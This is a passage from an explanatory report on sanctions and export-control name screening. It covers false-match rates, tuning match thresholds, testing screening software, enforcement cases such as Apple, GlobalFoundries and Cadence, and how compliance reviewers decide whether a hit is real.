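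The summaries don't give the number of true matches or of parties screened, so neither rate can be worked out. The directorate started about 390 Blue Lantern checks in 2025, or about one for every 445 of the 173,514 matches, but this ratio doesn't show how many matches were true, because a true match need not lead to a check and officials can order a check for other reasons. The watch list also has more than ten times as many entries as the Consolidated Screening List has parties, so a match on it often concerns someone whom exporters may legally supply.

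Universities are exporters too, since they ship equipment and samples abroad and share controlled technology with foreign researchers. *2023 Screening Survey Results* (Nelson, 2023) reports answers from 71 US universities about whom they screen. Sixty-one screened foreign shipments, but only 15 screened all of them. One respondent no longer screened every foreign shipment because the work was becoming a burden on the shipping department. Thirty of the 69 universities that reported their staffing had the equivalent of one full-time export control employee or less.

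The survey results contain no counts of hits or true matches. Thirty-nine universities were developing new procedures at the time, and the list of those procedures includes "reporting metrics" once. Stony Brook University's *Restricted Entity Screening* tells staff that many potential matches are false positives but gives no number.

A typical university would struggle to measure its own rates because it rarely encounters a listed party. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity Summary Report* for fiscal year 2021 lists 899 export control reviews of contracts, visa applications, material transfers and items for export, but does not report screening hits. If each review involved one party and the invented rates from the first example applied, the university would get about 18 false hits a year and encounter a listed party about once every 22 years. Its false-match share would be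 100% in nearly every year, however good or bad its software was.

The only figure for freight comes from Descartes, which sells screening software to exporters and carriers. It describes a global logistics firm that had to review more than 50,000 denied-party alerts a day until new software cut this to between 20,000 and 25,000. Descartes doesn't name the firm, give the number of shipments screened, or report how many alerts were true matches before or after the change. The drop might reflect better matching, or the new software might be missing listed parties that the old software caught.

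The figure is also hard to reconcile with Descartes's estimate, on the same page, that a false alert takes five to ten minutes to investigate. At that pace, 50,000 alerts a day would take 4,200 to 8,300 hours, or the full working day of 500 to 1,000 people. The firm may have employed that many, but it seems more likely that reviewers dismissed most alerts in seconds.

Descartes also mentions false alerts of "up to 95% in some businesses", and Constanzo cites estimates of over 90%. These are vendor figures in a sales context, and readers can't check them because neither source names the businesses or says who made the estimates.

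Researchers face the same lack of data. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) describes sanctions data as typically proprietary or restricted. It introduced a public test set for matching sanctions records, the first of its kind as far as its authors knew. Even a good public test set can't show how many false hits an exporter gets, because that depends on the exporter's own customers.

### Evidence from banks and lenders

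Banks screen far more names than most exporters, and lawmakers have taken an interest in banks' false hits because they delay payments. JD Supra's *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening* quotes the preamble to an EU law on payments that must arrive within seconds. According to the preamble, when banks screen each payment, "the large majority" of the payments they flag do not involve a listed person. The European Commission's summary of its impact assessment for the law lists ending payment failures caused by false hits as an objective.

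This is better evidence than a sales page, since EU lawmakers had no software to sell, but "large majority" could mean 80% or 99.9%. The phrase also refers to payments rather than customers, so a bank that flags the same innocent customer on 50 payments has 50 false hits.

Puranam (2025), in *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?*, gives a more precise vendor figure. Puranam's employer, SentiLink, sells software that checks US loan applicants and other consumers against OFAC's list. It reviewed past cases in which older screening products had flagged thousands of people. In a sample checked by hand, an estimated 98% to 99% of the alerts were false.

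Unlike the other vendor figures, this one has a stated method, a manual review of sampled alerts. But Puranam doesn't say how large the sample was, how SentiLink chose it or which products it covered, and SentiLink competes with those products. The remaining 1% to 2% also seems high for ordinary American consumers. If 5,000 people were flagged, 50 to 100 of them would be sanctioned. Some of these may be alerts that the reviewers could not clear.

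Both kinds of evidence have limits for exporters. A lender screens people and usually knows their dates of birth, while an exporter mostly screens companies and often has only a name and address. A lender's share of false matches could therefore be higher or lower than an exporter's, though the arithmetic suggests that both are high.

### *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

The best-documented account of how false matches affect people is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, one of the three large US credit reporting agencies, sells reports on consumers to banks, landlords and car dealers. In 2002 it introduced an optional extra service called OFAC Name Screen Alert, which used another company's software to compare consumers' names with OFAC's list. At the time of the case, TransUnion compared only first and last names. If both matched those of a listed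 person, it added an alert to the credit report calling the consumer a "potential match".

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check on both of them, and Ramirez's report carried an alert that his name matched one in the OFAC database. A salesman told him that Nissan would not sell him the car because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife had to buy it in her own name.

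Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file the next day. The copy he received didn't mention the alert. A day later, TransUnion sent a separate letter telling him that his name was a potential match, but it left out the summary of consumer rights that the law required with each disclosure. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and cancelled a planned trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

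In February 2012 Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. He sued on behalf of all 8,185 people in the United States, including himself, to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between 1 January and 26 July 2011. The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to potential creditors in that period, but not those of the other 6,332.

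A jury awarded $7,337.30 to everyone in the class, more than $60 million in total. Punitive damages made up $6,353.08 of each award, and statutory damages the other $984.22. An appeals court reduced the punitive damages to $3,936.88 per member, which lowered the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that only people who had suffered a concrete harm could sue for damages in federal court. The 1,853 people met that test because TransUnion had told other businesses that they might be terrorists or serious criminals. TransUnion argued that "potential match" was not literally false, but the majority found the harm close enough to that of defamation. It ruled that the other 6,332 could not sue over the alerts, which it compared to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. Only Ramirez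 himself could sue on two further claims about the format of TransUnion's letters. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

The 8,185 people are those who received a particular letter in a period of about seven months. A false-match share can't be calculated from that total, because it doesn't show how many consumers TransUnion screened. Ramirez was the only member of the class whose experience the jury heard about, and it is unknown how many of the other 1,852 lost a loan, a flat or a car.

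The case shows that exact name matches can be false too, not just fuzzy ones. Thousands of law-abiding Americans, in the opinion's words, "happen to share a first and last name" with someone on the list. Raising the threshold would not have helped them, since identical names score 100 at any setting. Comparing dates of birth or addresses could have distinguished many of them from the listed person, but TransUnion compared neither.

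The ruling concerns credit reports and sets no rules for exporters. An exporter that holds an order to check a hit usually tells no one outside the company, so the customer may notice only a late delivery. The harm grows if the exporter shares the suspicion, for example by telling a distributor that its buyer appears to be on a sanctions list.

### Whose names produce the most hits

A listed name produces many false matches when it is common among customers. Suppose that one contact in 5,000 shares a name with one listed person, and one in a million shares a name with another. In a database of 100,000 contacts, the first list entry produces about 20 false matches, while the second produces about one for every ten exporters of that size.

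Puranam gives Mohamed, Kim and Alvarez as examples of names that screening systems flag disproportionately. Each is common in particular communities and appears on OFAC's list. Manny Alvarez, a newly hired executive at the online lender Affirm, applied for a loan from the company on his first day. Affirm's system rejected him at once because it had matched him with Manuel Alvarez Aguirre, a sanctioned Cuban official. Manny Alvarez could get the mistake fixed quickly because he worked there.

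Shortened names make false matches more common, since a loose system may match "J. Kim" with Jong-il Kim, or "F. Mohamed" with Faisal Mohamed Al-Zahrani. Exporters are likely to see this often because shipping papers and purchase orders tend to identify contacts by initial and surname. OFAC's entries can also cause confusion because some list several dates of birth or a range of years. If the software gives little weight to a different birth year, it keeps hits that the date should have ruled out.

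False matches also recur for the same people, because exporters screen the same contact several times. A contact called Mohamed Ali can cause a delay at every check, while a colleague with an unusual name never causes one.

Company names produce false matches for similar reasons, especially when they consist mostly of generic words such as "systems" and "logistics". OpenSanctions gives the example of "ISIS", which often triggers alerts. It is the name of both a terrorist group and an Egyptian goddess after whom people have named businesses and daughters. The customer record may contain only a name and perhaps a country, so the software may have no other information to rule out the match.

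The size of these differences is unknown. Puranam gives no hit rates by name or ethnic group, and warns only that systems relying on names "may well end up over-flagging" people from some communities. Some unevenness is almost certain because the mechanism is so simple, but a fair test would compare false-alarm rates for each group using the same software and lists.

The same groups of names can also produce more missed matches, as Huyut's test of Turkish spellings showed. So a screening system can flag many innocent people with common Arabic names while missing listed people who spell theirs differently. Loosening the match to catch those listed people would also flag more innocent ones.

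### Does a high false-match share mean a bad system?

Even very good software will have a high false-match share when only five parties in 100,000 are listed, so a share of 99% does not by itself show that a system is bad. Constanzo calls a high false positive rate a sign of an inefficient system, but also warns that a system with no false hits is probably missing listed parties. His warning is right. His criticism of high rates is fair if "rate" means the false-alarm rate, but if it means the false-match share, nearly every exporter with ordinary customers would count as having an inefficient system.

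The share can even favour the worse system. The table compares two invented products on the same 100,000 parties, five of them listed.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Listed parties found (average) | 4.75 | 2 |
| False hits | 2,000 | 100 |
| False-match share | 99.8% | 98.0% |

Product B has a lower share of false matches and far fewer hits to review, but it misses three of the five listed parties. An exporter who compared the two products only on that share would choose B.

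The extra work of reviewing more hits can be modest. At the five to ten minutes per review that Descartes suggests, Product A's hits would take between 170 and 330 hours to review, or roughly 35 to 70 hours for each listed party found. Given the penalties for a single violation, this is worthwhile if the reviewers recognize the true matches.

A reviewer who cleared all of Product A's hits without reading them would be right 99.8% of the time, but would let every listed party through. Descartes warns that large numbers of false alerts can make reviewers less attentive. This is plausible, but Descartes offers no measurements and sells a product to reduce false alerts. The number of hits per reviewer is probably a better guide to this danger than the share that are false. A reviewer can manage ten hits a day even if all of them are false, but 500 a day would leave less than a minute for each.

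An exporter can use its existing records to calculate its false-alarm rate, which is the number of unlisted parties flagged divided by the number screened. Recall is much harder to measure because the software produces no hit when it misses a listed party.

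## Tuning the system, and the listed parties it can miss

Exporters can reduce false matches by tuning their screening software, which means changing its settings. Reviewers notice the benefit immediately because they have fewer hits to check. But tuning can also make the software miss listed parties, and exporters have to look for those misses to find them. Several companies have discovered missed matches only after years of forbidden sales.

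### What each setting removes

The simplest change is to raise the threshold. In an example from LexisNexis, a search for Osama bin Laden gives the spelling "Usama" a score of 0.935, so an exporter who raised the threshold to 0.95 would miss that match. This matters little when a list entry includes many spellings, but the entry for an obscure trading company may have only one.

A higher threshold removes low-scoring hits, whether or not they are false. With edit distance, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would miss the listed insurer Mellat when it appears under its abbreviated name, but still flag the unrelated "Mellot".

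Requiring the customer's country to match the one in the list entry removes most false matches on shared names, including nearly every unlisted Mohamed Ali. It also removes true matches to listed firms that buy through an office abroad. If the invented listed firm Baltic Orion Electronics of St Petersburg orders through its sales office in Hamburg, a strict country rule deletes the match.

Address agreement can be a matter of degree. Thomson Reuters lets exporters choose how much the name counts when the system combines it with the address:

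score = w × name score + (1 − w) × address score

Here *w* is the weight of the name. A listed firm that has moved, with a name score of 95 and an address score of 50, reaches a threshold of 80 only if *w* is at least two-thirds. For an identical name to produce a hit whatever the address, *w* must be at least 0.8.

Setting the software to ignore common words stops them from inflating a score. Two invented firms, Norwood Electronics Corporation and Harwood Electronics Corporation, are 94% alike by edit distance. Without the last two words, they are only 71% alike and fall below most thresholds. But a firm called Electronics Corporation would then have no name left to compare. The setting can also create hits. If the software ignores both "shipping" and "electronics", Baltic Orion Shipping becomes identical to Baltic Orion Electronics.

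Matching persons only with persons prevents a company named after its founder from matching a listed individual with the same name. But it can miss a listed person if the customer record doesn't identify them as an individual. A sole trader may be both a person and a business, and a clerk may type a contact's name into the company field. Thomson Reuters tells users who are unsure to choose "Organization". This is sensible for a shop name, but the software could miss a listed person if it then skipped individuals.

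Dropping irrelevant lists is the safest change if the exporter knows what each list is for. LexisNexis offers a broad search that includes the FBI's ten most wanted fugitives and foreign cabinet members, few of whom are likely to be an exporter's customers. Its narrower option covers only OFAC's lists. An exporter who chose it to reduce false matches would also stop screening against BIS's Entity List, Denied Persons List and Unverified List.

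Accurate customer data, such as dates of birth and company registration numbers, can remove false matches without missing listed parties. The exporter has to collect these details before the hit appears, and many list entries don't include them. A wrong date or number can clear a listed party by mistake, so it is safer to investigate a mismatch than to dismiss the hit automatically.

### The published defaults

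The usual threshold is 80% at Thomson Reuters, and the default is 84% at LexisNexis. Neither vendor explains in its documentation how it chose the figure. LexisNexis does not allow a setting below 70%.

OFAC declines to recommend any particular score in the guidance for its own search tool, and BIS does not appear to publish a recommended threshold either. This is reasonable, since scores differ between products, but it leaves each exporter to justify its own choice, which is difficult without a test.

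### How to test a threshold

The most direct test is to screen names whose correct result is known. The exporter takes a sample of listed parties, alters their names as real customers might, and counts how many the software flags. The alterations should include typing errors, abbreviations, changed word order, company suffixes and foreign spellings. The exporter should count the results for each type separately, because a method that handles typing errors well can still miss foreign spellings, as in Huyut's experiment.

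The exporter then runs a month of real orders at the same thresholds to see how much work each threshold would create. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Planted variants found, of 500 | Hits from a month of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 410 | 300 |
| 85 | 455 | 700 |
| 80 | 480 | 1,500 |
| 75 | 486 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 85 to 80 finds 25 more variants and adds 800 hits, or 32 hits for each variant. Lowering it again to 75 finds only six more and adds 2,500 hits, or about 417 for each. Many exporters would stop at 80, but they should first look at the 20 variants still missing. If most are abbreviations, a longer list of abbreviations may recover them without adding thousands of hits.

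Software that finds every planted variant may still miss others. If it finds all *n*, the exporter can be 95% confident that the software's miss rate for such variants is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 200 variants, the miss rate could still be up to about 1.5%. This estimate covers only the kinds of variation in the test, and a tester who has never seen a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name will probably not include one.

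Testers also sample comparisons that score just below the threshold, which is often called below-the-line testing. An exporter with a threshold of 80 might run the software at 75 and have reviewers check some of the extra hits. If one is a listed party, the threshold was too high. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the threshold is right. Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 2,500 extra hits in the table and all are false. By the same rule, up to 1% of the 2,500, or 25, could still be true matches. With only a handful of listed parties among 100,000 customers, reviewers would usually find none even if the threshold were badly wrong.

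A labelled test set is a collection of comparisons that reviewers have marked as true or false matches. The exporter reruns it after every change and investigates any true match that disappears. Past hits are a convenient source, but a set built only from them contains no listed party that the old settings missed, so the exporter also needs to add planted variants and cases from other companies' settlements.

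Testers should enter planted names through the ordinary order form as well as the search box. A search tests the matching, while a dummy order also tests whether the name reaches the matching software. The tester can put the listed party's name in the buyer field of one order, the delivery address of another and the account contact field of a third.

Before a change takes effect, someone other than the person whose workload it reduces should approve it in writing. The record should include the old and new settings, the test results and the reason for accepting any new misses. A new software version, a change in a list's format or a first sale in a country that uses a different script is a reason to test again.

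### What bank supervisors ask for

Financial regulators have written far more about such tests than export agencies have. New York's Part 504, a state rule in force since 2017, requires the banks and other financial firms it covers to test their sanctions filters before and after installation. The tests cover the input data, the matching logic and whether the threshold suits the firm's risks, though the rule sets no minimum threshold. Firms must keep reviewing these settings and document the design, and a board or senior officer certifies compliance each year.

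The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also tests firms' screening. In its 2023 review of sanctions controls at more than 90 firms, it used test data and found some systems too sensitive and others not sensitive enough. It also criticised firms that relied on an outside supplier without understanding how the supplier had set up the tool. A year later it fined Starling Bank about £29 million, partly because the bank's automated screening had for years compared customers with only a fraction of the UK sanctions list, a gap that adjusting the match threshold could not fix.

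The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2022 paper on name screening covers how financial institutions set and check their matching parameters. The 2019 guidance from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes screening as one control among several and bases its settings on each bank's risks.

All four address financial institutions, which have more customers and larger compliance departments than most exporters. A small manufacturer can't staff a validation team like a bank's, but it can test its screening in an afternoon by entering 50 altered names in dummy orders.

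### Checking customers instead of payments

The EU reduced one kind of false match by changing when banks screen rather than how strictly they screen. Its Instant Payments Regulation (2024/886) requires instant payments to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a person to review a hit. Because most flagged payments are false hits, a bank that screened every instant payment would often have to reject legitimate ones.

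Since January 2025, banks offering instant payments in the euro area have had to check all their customers against the EU's lists of people and firms with frozen assets. They must do this immediately after a list changes and at least once every calendar day. They must not screen the payer and payee against those lists again during an instant payment, because each bank has already checked its own customer.

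With customer screening, a bank can investigate an innocent customer's resemblance to a listed person once, separately from any payment, and record the result, instead of reviewing the same hit at every payment. It can do this without changing the threshold. However, the rule does not cover every sanctions list, so a bank that also applies US sanctions may still flag the payment.

An exporter can borrow part of this design by screening its customer file every day and clearing false matches before an order arrives, but it still has to check the parties to each order. The EU system works because a bank with the same duty has checked the person at each end of the payment. In a shipment, the consignee may be someone no one has screened, and a new forwarder may be added on the day the goods leave.

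### Apple and a Slovenian suffix

On 24 February 2015, OFAC put SIS, a Slovenian software company, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on the SDN List as narcotics traffickers. SIS sold apps through Apple's App Store. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple's tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

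OFAC does not identify the tool or its threshold, but edit distance shows how much depends on cleaning the text.

| Treatment | Apple's record | List entry | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SIS DOO | SIS d.o.o. | 40% |
| Capitals ignored | sis doo | sis d.o.o. | 70% |
| Capitals ignored, full stops replaced by spaces | sis doo | sis d o o | 78% |
| Capitals ignored, full stops deleted | sis doo | sis doo | 100% |

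At a threshold of 80 or 84, only the last treatment produces a hit. A threshold of 40 would also have caught the untreated name, but it could match two seven-letter names that differ in four letters. Apple's remedy was to reconfigure the tool to handle spelling, capitals and each country's company suffixes, and to review the tool's logic every year.

Apple had two other chances to identify the company. Its records contained the company's address, which matched the one on the list, and Stjepanovic's full name. But Apple did not screen his name, because the account listed him as an "account administrator" and Apple screened only people identified as "developers".

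SIS then transferred some apps to one company and the rest to another, and Apple did no additional screening. In February 2017, Apple identified SIS using an improved tool and stopped payments on the SIS account, but for several months it continued to pay the other company that had taken over SIS apps. Apple itself reported the matter to OFAC and settled for $466,912. It had collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded the apps.

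A similar failure affected Cobham, an aerospace and defence supplier, which screened a blocked party, got no match and went ahead with the sale (Report on Supply Chain Compliance, 2020). OFAC explained in its 2018 notice that the software returned only entries containing every word of the search, even though the user had selected "fuzzy". The customer was Almaz Antey Telecommunications, and the extra word kept the software from matching it to Almaz-Antey, a listed Russian arms maker. A test with a few planted names would have shown that the setting did not do fuzzy matching.

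### GlobalFoundries and the wrong "ship to"

GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, makes silicon wafers for other companies and often sends them directly to a contractor that tests and packages the chips. In February 2020, a Chinese customer asked GlobalFoundries to send the customer's wafers to SJ Semiconductor (SJS), which was not yet listed. BIS added SJS to the Entity List that December because of its ties to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

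GlobalFoundries' software automatically screened the "sold to" and "ship to" parties in each transaction. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) explains that someone had entered the customer, rather than SJS, as the "ship to" party. SJS's name and address were in the address field, but the software did not screen SJS as a party. Between February 2021 and October 2022, GlobalFoundries sent SJS 74 shipments worth $17,101,679 without a licence.

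A second customer of GlobalFoundries also used SJS, and for that customer the staff had entered SJS correctly. When BIS listed SJS, the system blocked those shipments until BIS granted a licence. The same software let other deliveries to SJS through, which is clear evidence that the name matching worked and the fault lay in the order data.

The software was comparing the wrong company's name, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. Searching the address field for listed names would have found SJS. A full address comparison might have found it too, if a match on address alone was enough for a hit. If the system averaged an address score of 100 with a name score of 20, the result would be 60, and the shipment would still go ahead.

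GlobalFoundries reported the shipments itself and was fined $500,000, about 3% of their value (MLex, *GlobalFoundries fined $500,000 by US export controls office*, 2024). Checking the delivery addresses on a sample of shipping labels against the parties on the screening record could have revealed the mistake much earlier.

### Cadence and the university's other name

Cadence, a US company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. From 2002 its Chinese subsidiary had a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. BIS later identified CSCC as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university that it had added to the Entity List in February 2015. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* describes 56 sales and loans to CSCC between 2015 and 2020, worth $45,305,317.

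Name matching at any useful threshold would have missed CSCC, because its name has no word in common with the university's. BIS did not add CSCC to the university's entry until June 2022, almost two years after the sales ended.

The address was a better clue. Cadence's customer database listed CSCC at 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist. The university's campus includes 54 Deya Road, and the two street addresses are 85% alike by edit distance. But BIS added 47 and 109 Deya Road to the entry only in June 2019. "54 Beiya Road" is 69% like "47 Deya Road". Adding "Changsha, China" to both raises the similarity to 86%, above both published defaults.

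An address check could therefore have produced a hit in roughly the last year of the sales, if Cadence had counted an address match on its own as a hit. The same setting would also flag many unrelated addresses, because the long city and country names raise the score for any short street address in Changsha. It would not have flagged the sales before June 2019.

Cadence's staff had much stronger evidence. In May 2015, an employee in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC or use the university's name in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Sales staff addressed training invitations for CSCC's people to the university, and engineers supervised an installation on its campus. In April 2020, a credit manager noted that there was "literally nothing" about CSCC in English. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to CSCC.

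Cadence's US lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in export rules led them to look more closely at customers, and they stopped the sales. In the 2025 settlement, BIS imposed a $95 million penalty because the company knew, or had reason to know, who the end user was. Cadence also pleaded guilty in a Justice Department case, and the combined penalties came to more than $140 million.

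The order also describes a different failure at Cadence, where three customers (Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron) downloaded software after BIS had listed them. Cadence had procedures for ending business with newly listed customers, but gaps in its systems still allowed the downloads. Most of the software needed licence keys, which the customers did not receive. To prevent the downloads, Cadence would have had to connect its screening results to every system that could deliver a product.

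### Nvidia's no-sell list and Megaspeed

Companies can refuse customers that no government has listed. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, keeps its own no-sell list. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee why Nvidia had added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, to that list.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, blacklisted Megaspeed after it was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes during a site visit, according to testimony quoted in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026). Huang testified that he had learned the reason only that week. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Huang could not immediately confirm whether Nvidia had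 told the Commerce Department of its concerns.

Reports of the testimony differ on the date. Forlini gives July 2025, while The News International gives June, as Nvidia did in an earlier statement. When a senator asked about Megaspeed's place on the no-sell list, Huang replied that it was "not because of ownership", according to the partial transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner.

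Nvidia based this decision on what its staff encountered at the site; government lists could not have prompted it. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department did not add the company and six affiliates to the Entity List until November 2026, over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Before then, a search for "Megaspeed" on that list could have returned only a false match or nothing, whatever the threshold.

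A no-sell list has the same weaknesses as a government one. Huang testified that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines for data centres, so a listed company may buy from Nvidia's customer rather than from Nvidia. The list stops that delivery only if the computer maker applies it too. The list can also miss affiliates. Huang said that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

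Huang also told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He did not name Megaspeed as the smuggler, and he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The refusal to open boxes was a reason for suspicion, but the testimony did not establish what was in them.

### Which misses a lower threshold would have caught

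Only the Apple case was mainly a problem of name scores. A low enough threshold would have flagged SIS, but it would also have produced many false matches, which deleting the full stops and ignoring capitals would have avoided. Cobham's software needed a different matching rule, because a filter that requires every word to match can exclude the listed party before the threshold applies.

For Cadence, a lower threshold for address matches might have helped after June 2019, but it would have produced many false matches in the same city and would not have connected the two names. GlobalFoundries needed to enter the right party in the right field. Megaspeed was not a missed match while it was on no government list.

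These cases are not a random sample, because agencies publish the violations they discover or that companies report. A listed customer whose match score fell just below the threshold may never be discovered. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate what share of all misses a lower threshold would prevent, but they are good reason for an exporter to test its order forms and text cleaning before accepting thousands of extra hits.

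## How a reviewer decides whether a hit is real

When the software raises a hit, a person usually has to decide whether the customer is the listed party. Compliance staff call this review *adjudication*. The reviewer compares what the exporter knows about the customer with the list entry, looking for details that confirm the match or rule it out. This takes seconds if a customer's surname has matched the name of a ship, but it can take days if two companies have nearly the same name, because the reviewer has to wait for documents.

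### One hit, from alert to decision

The invented Hamburg company Baltic Orion Elektronik scored 91 against Baltic Orion Electronics of St Petersburg. Suppose the St Petersburg firm is on BIS's Entity List, and the Hamburg company has ordered two office servers from the Californian manufacturer.

The manufacturer first puts the order on hold so that the warehouse can't ship it during the review. Noah (2023) gives exporters the same advice in *How to Respond to a Denied Party Screening Match*. The reviewer then checks which list produced the hit and reads the whole entry. There may be several entries to read. Noah, whose company sells screening software, shows a search for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation under US sanctions. The search returned 73 possible matches from several countries' lists, with scores from 66% to 100%.

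Next, the reviewer compares the two companies. Entity List entries usually contain only names, aliases and addresses, so the reviewer has to get other details from company registers and websites.

| Detail | Listed firm | Customer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of party | Company | Company | Doesn't rule out a match |
| Name | Baltic Orion Electronics | Baltic Orion Elektronik | Same name in German |
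| Address | St Petersburg | Hamburg | Different, but could be a branch |
| Director | I. Sokolov | J. Petersen | Probably different firms |
| Business | Electronic components | Marine radios | Probably different firms |

The reviewer can't clear this hit on the name, and the address is only weak evidence, since a listed firm can open an office abroad. The reviewer gets an extract from the German commercial register, which is safer than a copy from the customer. The reviewer also asks the customer who owns the company and who will use the servers. This request is best worded as routine, because the customer is probably innocent.

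The extract shows that the company registered in Hamburg in 1974, that two members of the Petersen family own it, and that it has no Russian parent company. The reviewer clears the hit and releases the order.

Different documents would have led to a different decision:

- If the Hamburg office were a branch of the St Petersburg firm, the hit would be a true match. The manufacturer would have to apply for a licence or refuse the order.
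- If the St Petersburg firm owned a separate company in Hamburg, the customer itself would not be the listed party. The reviewer should still escalate the case to the export compliance officer, who may ask BIS for guidance, because the servers could end up with the owner.
- If the customer refused to say who owned it, the reviewer could not resolve the red flag, and the manufacturer should not ship.

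A sale may still need checking after the reviewer has established that the customer is not the listed party. If a shop that sells marine radios had ordered a rack of AI servers, for example, the reviewer would need to find out why.

The reviewer should finish by recording the decision, the evidence for it, the date and their own name. The decision and evidence might read, "Entity List hit, score 91. Customer registered in Hamburg since 1974, owned by the Petersen family, no Russian parent or branch. Register extract attached." Writing only "Not a match" leaves nothing for anyone to check later. BIS requires exporters to keep their export records for five years, and since March 2025 OFAC has required ten.

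### How much evidence is enough

A reviewer needs strong evidence to confirm a match, because nearly all hits are false. With the invented rates used earlier, there were about 420 false hits for every true match. Each detail that agrees raises the odds of a true match by this rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of true matches with the detail ÷ share of false matches with it)

Suppose the customer had been in St Petersburg too. If half of true matches share a city with the list entry but only 2% of false ones do, the shared city multiplies the odds by 25, from 1 in 420 to about 1 in 17, a probability of about 6%. If the director's name also agrees, which happens in 60% of true matches but only 0.1% of false ones, that multiplies the odds by another 600 and raises the probability to 97%.

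These shares are invented, and the rule overstates the odds when two details tend to occur together. But it shows why one matching detail rarely confirms a hit, and why the reviewer can't clear a customer just because a true match is unlikely. A 6% chance of supplying a listed party is far too high when a register extract could settle the question.

### The current wording of OFAC's steps

OFAC publishes steps for judging a match in the fifth of its frequently asked questions (FAQ 5). Two versions are in circulation. The current one dates from 9 September 2026, when OFAC announced that it had amended FAQ 5 and nine other FAQs, in a notice quoted in Mr. Sanctions' *September 9, 2026* (2026). The older version, from January 2015, is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends with a call to OFAC's hotline. The reference site sanctions.org prints both under *When screening for sanctions, how do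 I determine if I have a valid match*, and marks the current one with the September date.

OFAC now recommends six steps:

1. Find out which list the hit comes from. If another agency keeps that list, contact that agency.
2. Check whether the hit concerns a listed name or something else, such as a sanctioned country or a company that blocked parties own. Consider escalating anything other than a listed name.
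3. Compare the whole list entry with all the available information about the party, and ask for documents if necessary. If the reviewer can reasonably determine that the match is not valid, the transaction may go ahead.
4. If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, follow the company's procedure for likely matches. Once the match is confirmed, check whether a licence or exemption allows the transaction.
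5. If not, block the property or reject the transaction, depending on the sanctions.
6. Report the blocking or rejection within ten business days, and keep records of the investigation.

The fifth step matters to an exporter that has already taken a deposit. If the customer is on the SDN List, the exporter has to freeze the deposit in a separate, interest-bearing account and can't cancel the order and refund the money. If the sale is forbidden only because of the destination, and no blocked party has an interest in it, the exporter rejects the transaction instead.

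The new wording leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, as the table shows.

| Situation | 2015 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first or last name agrees | Not a valid match | May not be a valid match |
| Several details agree | Call OFAC's hotline | Decide under the company's own procedures |
| Keeping a record of the review | Not mentioned | Record the steps taken and the information used |

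OFAC also states that it "does not confirm potential matches or false positives". An editor's note at sanctions.org says this is apparently OFAC's first such statement. The editor reads the phrase "reasonably determine" in the third step as a sign that OFAC will tolerate some mistakes. OFAC may do so when it decides on a penalty, but the FAQ does not remove strict liability for a forbidden transaction.

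However, another OFAC answer, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), still recommends discussing a case with OFAC before blocking a transaction, unless the match is exact or the reviewer has other information that confirms it. The September notice doesn't amend that answer. Exporters can still ask the hotline about the guidance, but they should plan to make the decision themselves.

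Reviewers can also use *weak aliases*, which are names so generic that OFAC doesn't expect anyone to screen for them. OFAC's *Weak Aliases* gives the example of Hacene Allane, whose weak aliases include "Hassan the Old". Screening every customer for that nickname would produce many false matches. But if a customer called H. Allane has already produced a hit, finding the nickname in the correspondence would help confirm it.

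### Near matches and addresses under BIS's guidance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes a stricter position on near matches. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on address screening treats a name or address that nearly matches an Entity List entry as a red flag. The exporter should then compare details such as company officers, business activities and contact information. If it cannot rule out an address match with confidence because of differences in spelling or in room and floor details, it should treat the addresses as matching or ask BIS for guidance.

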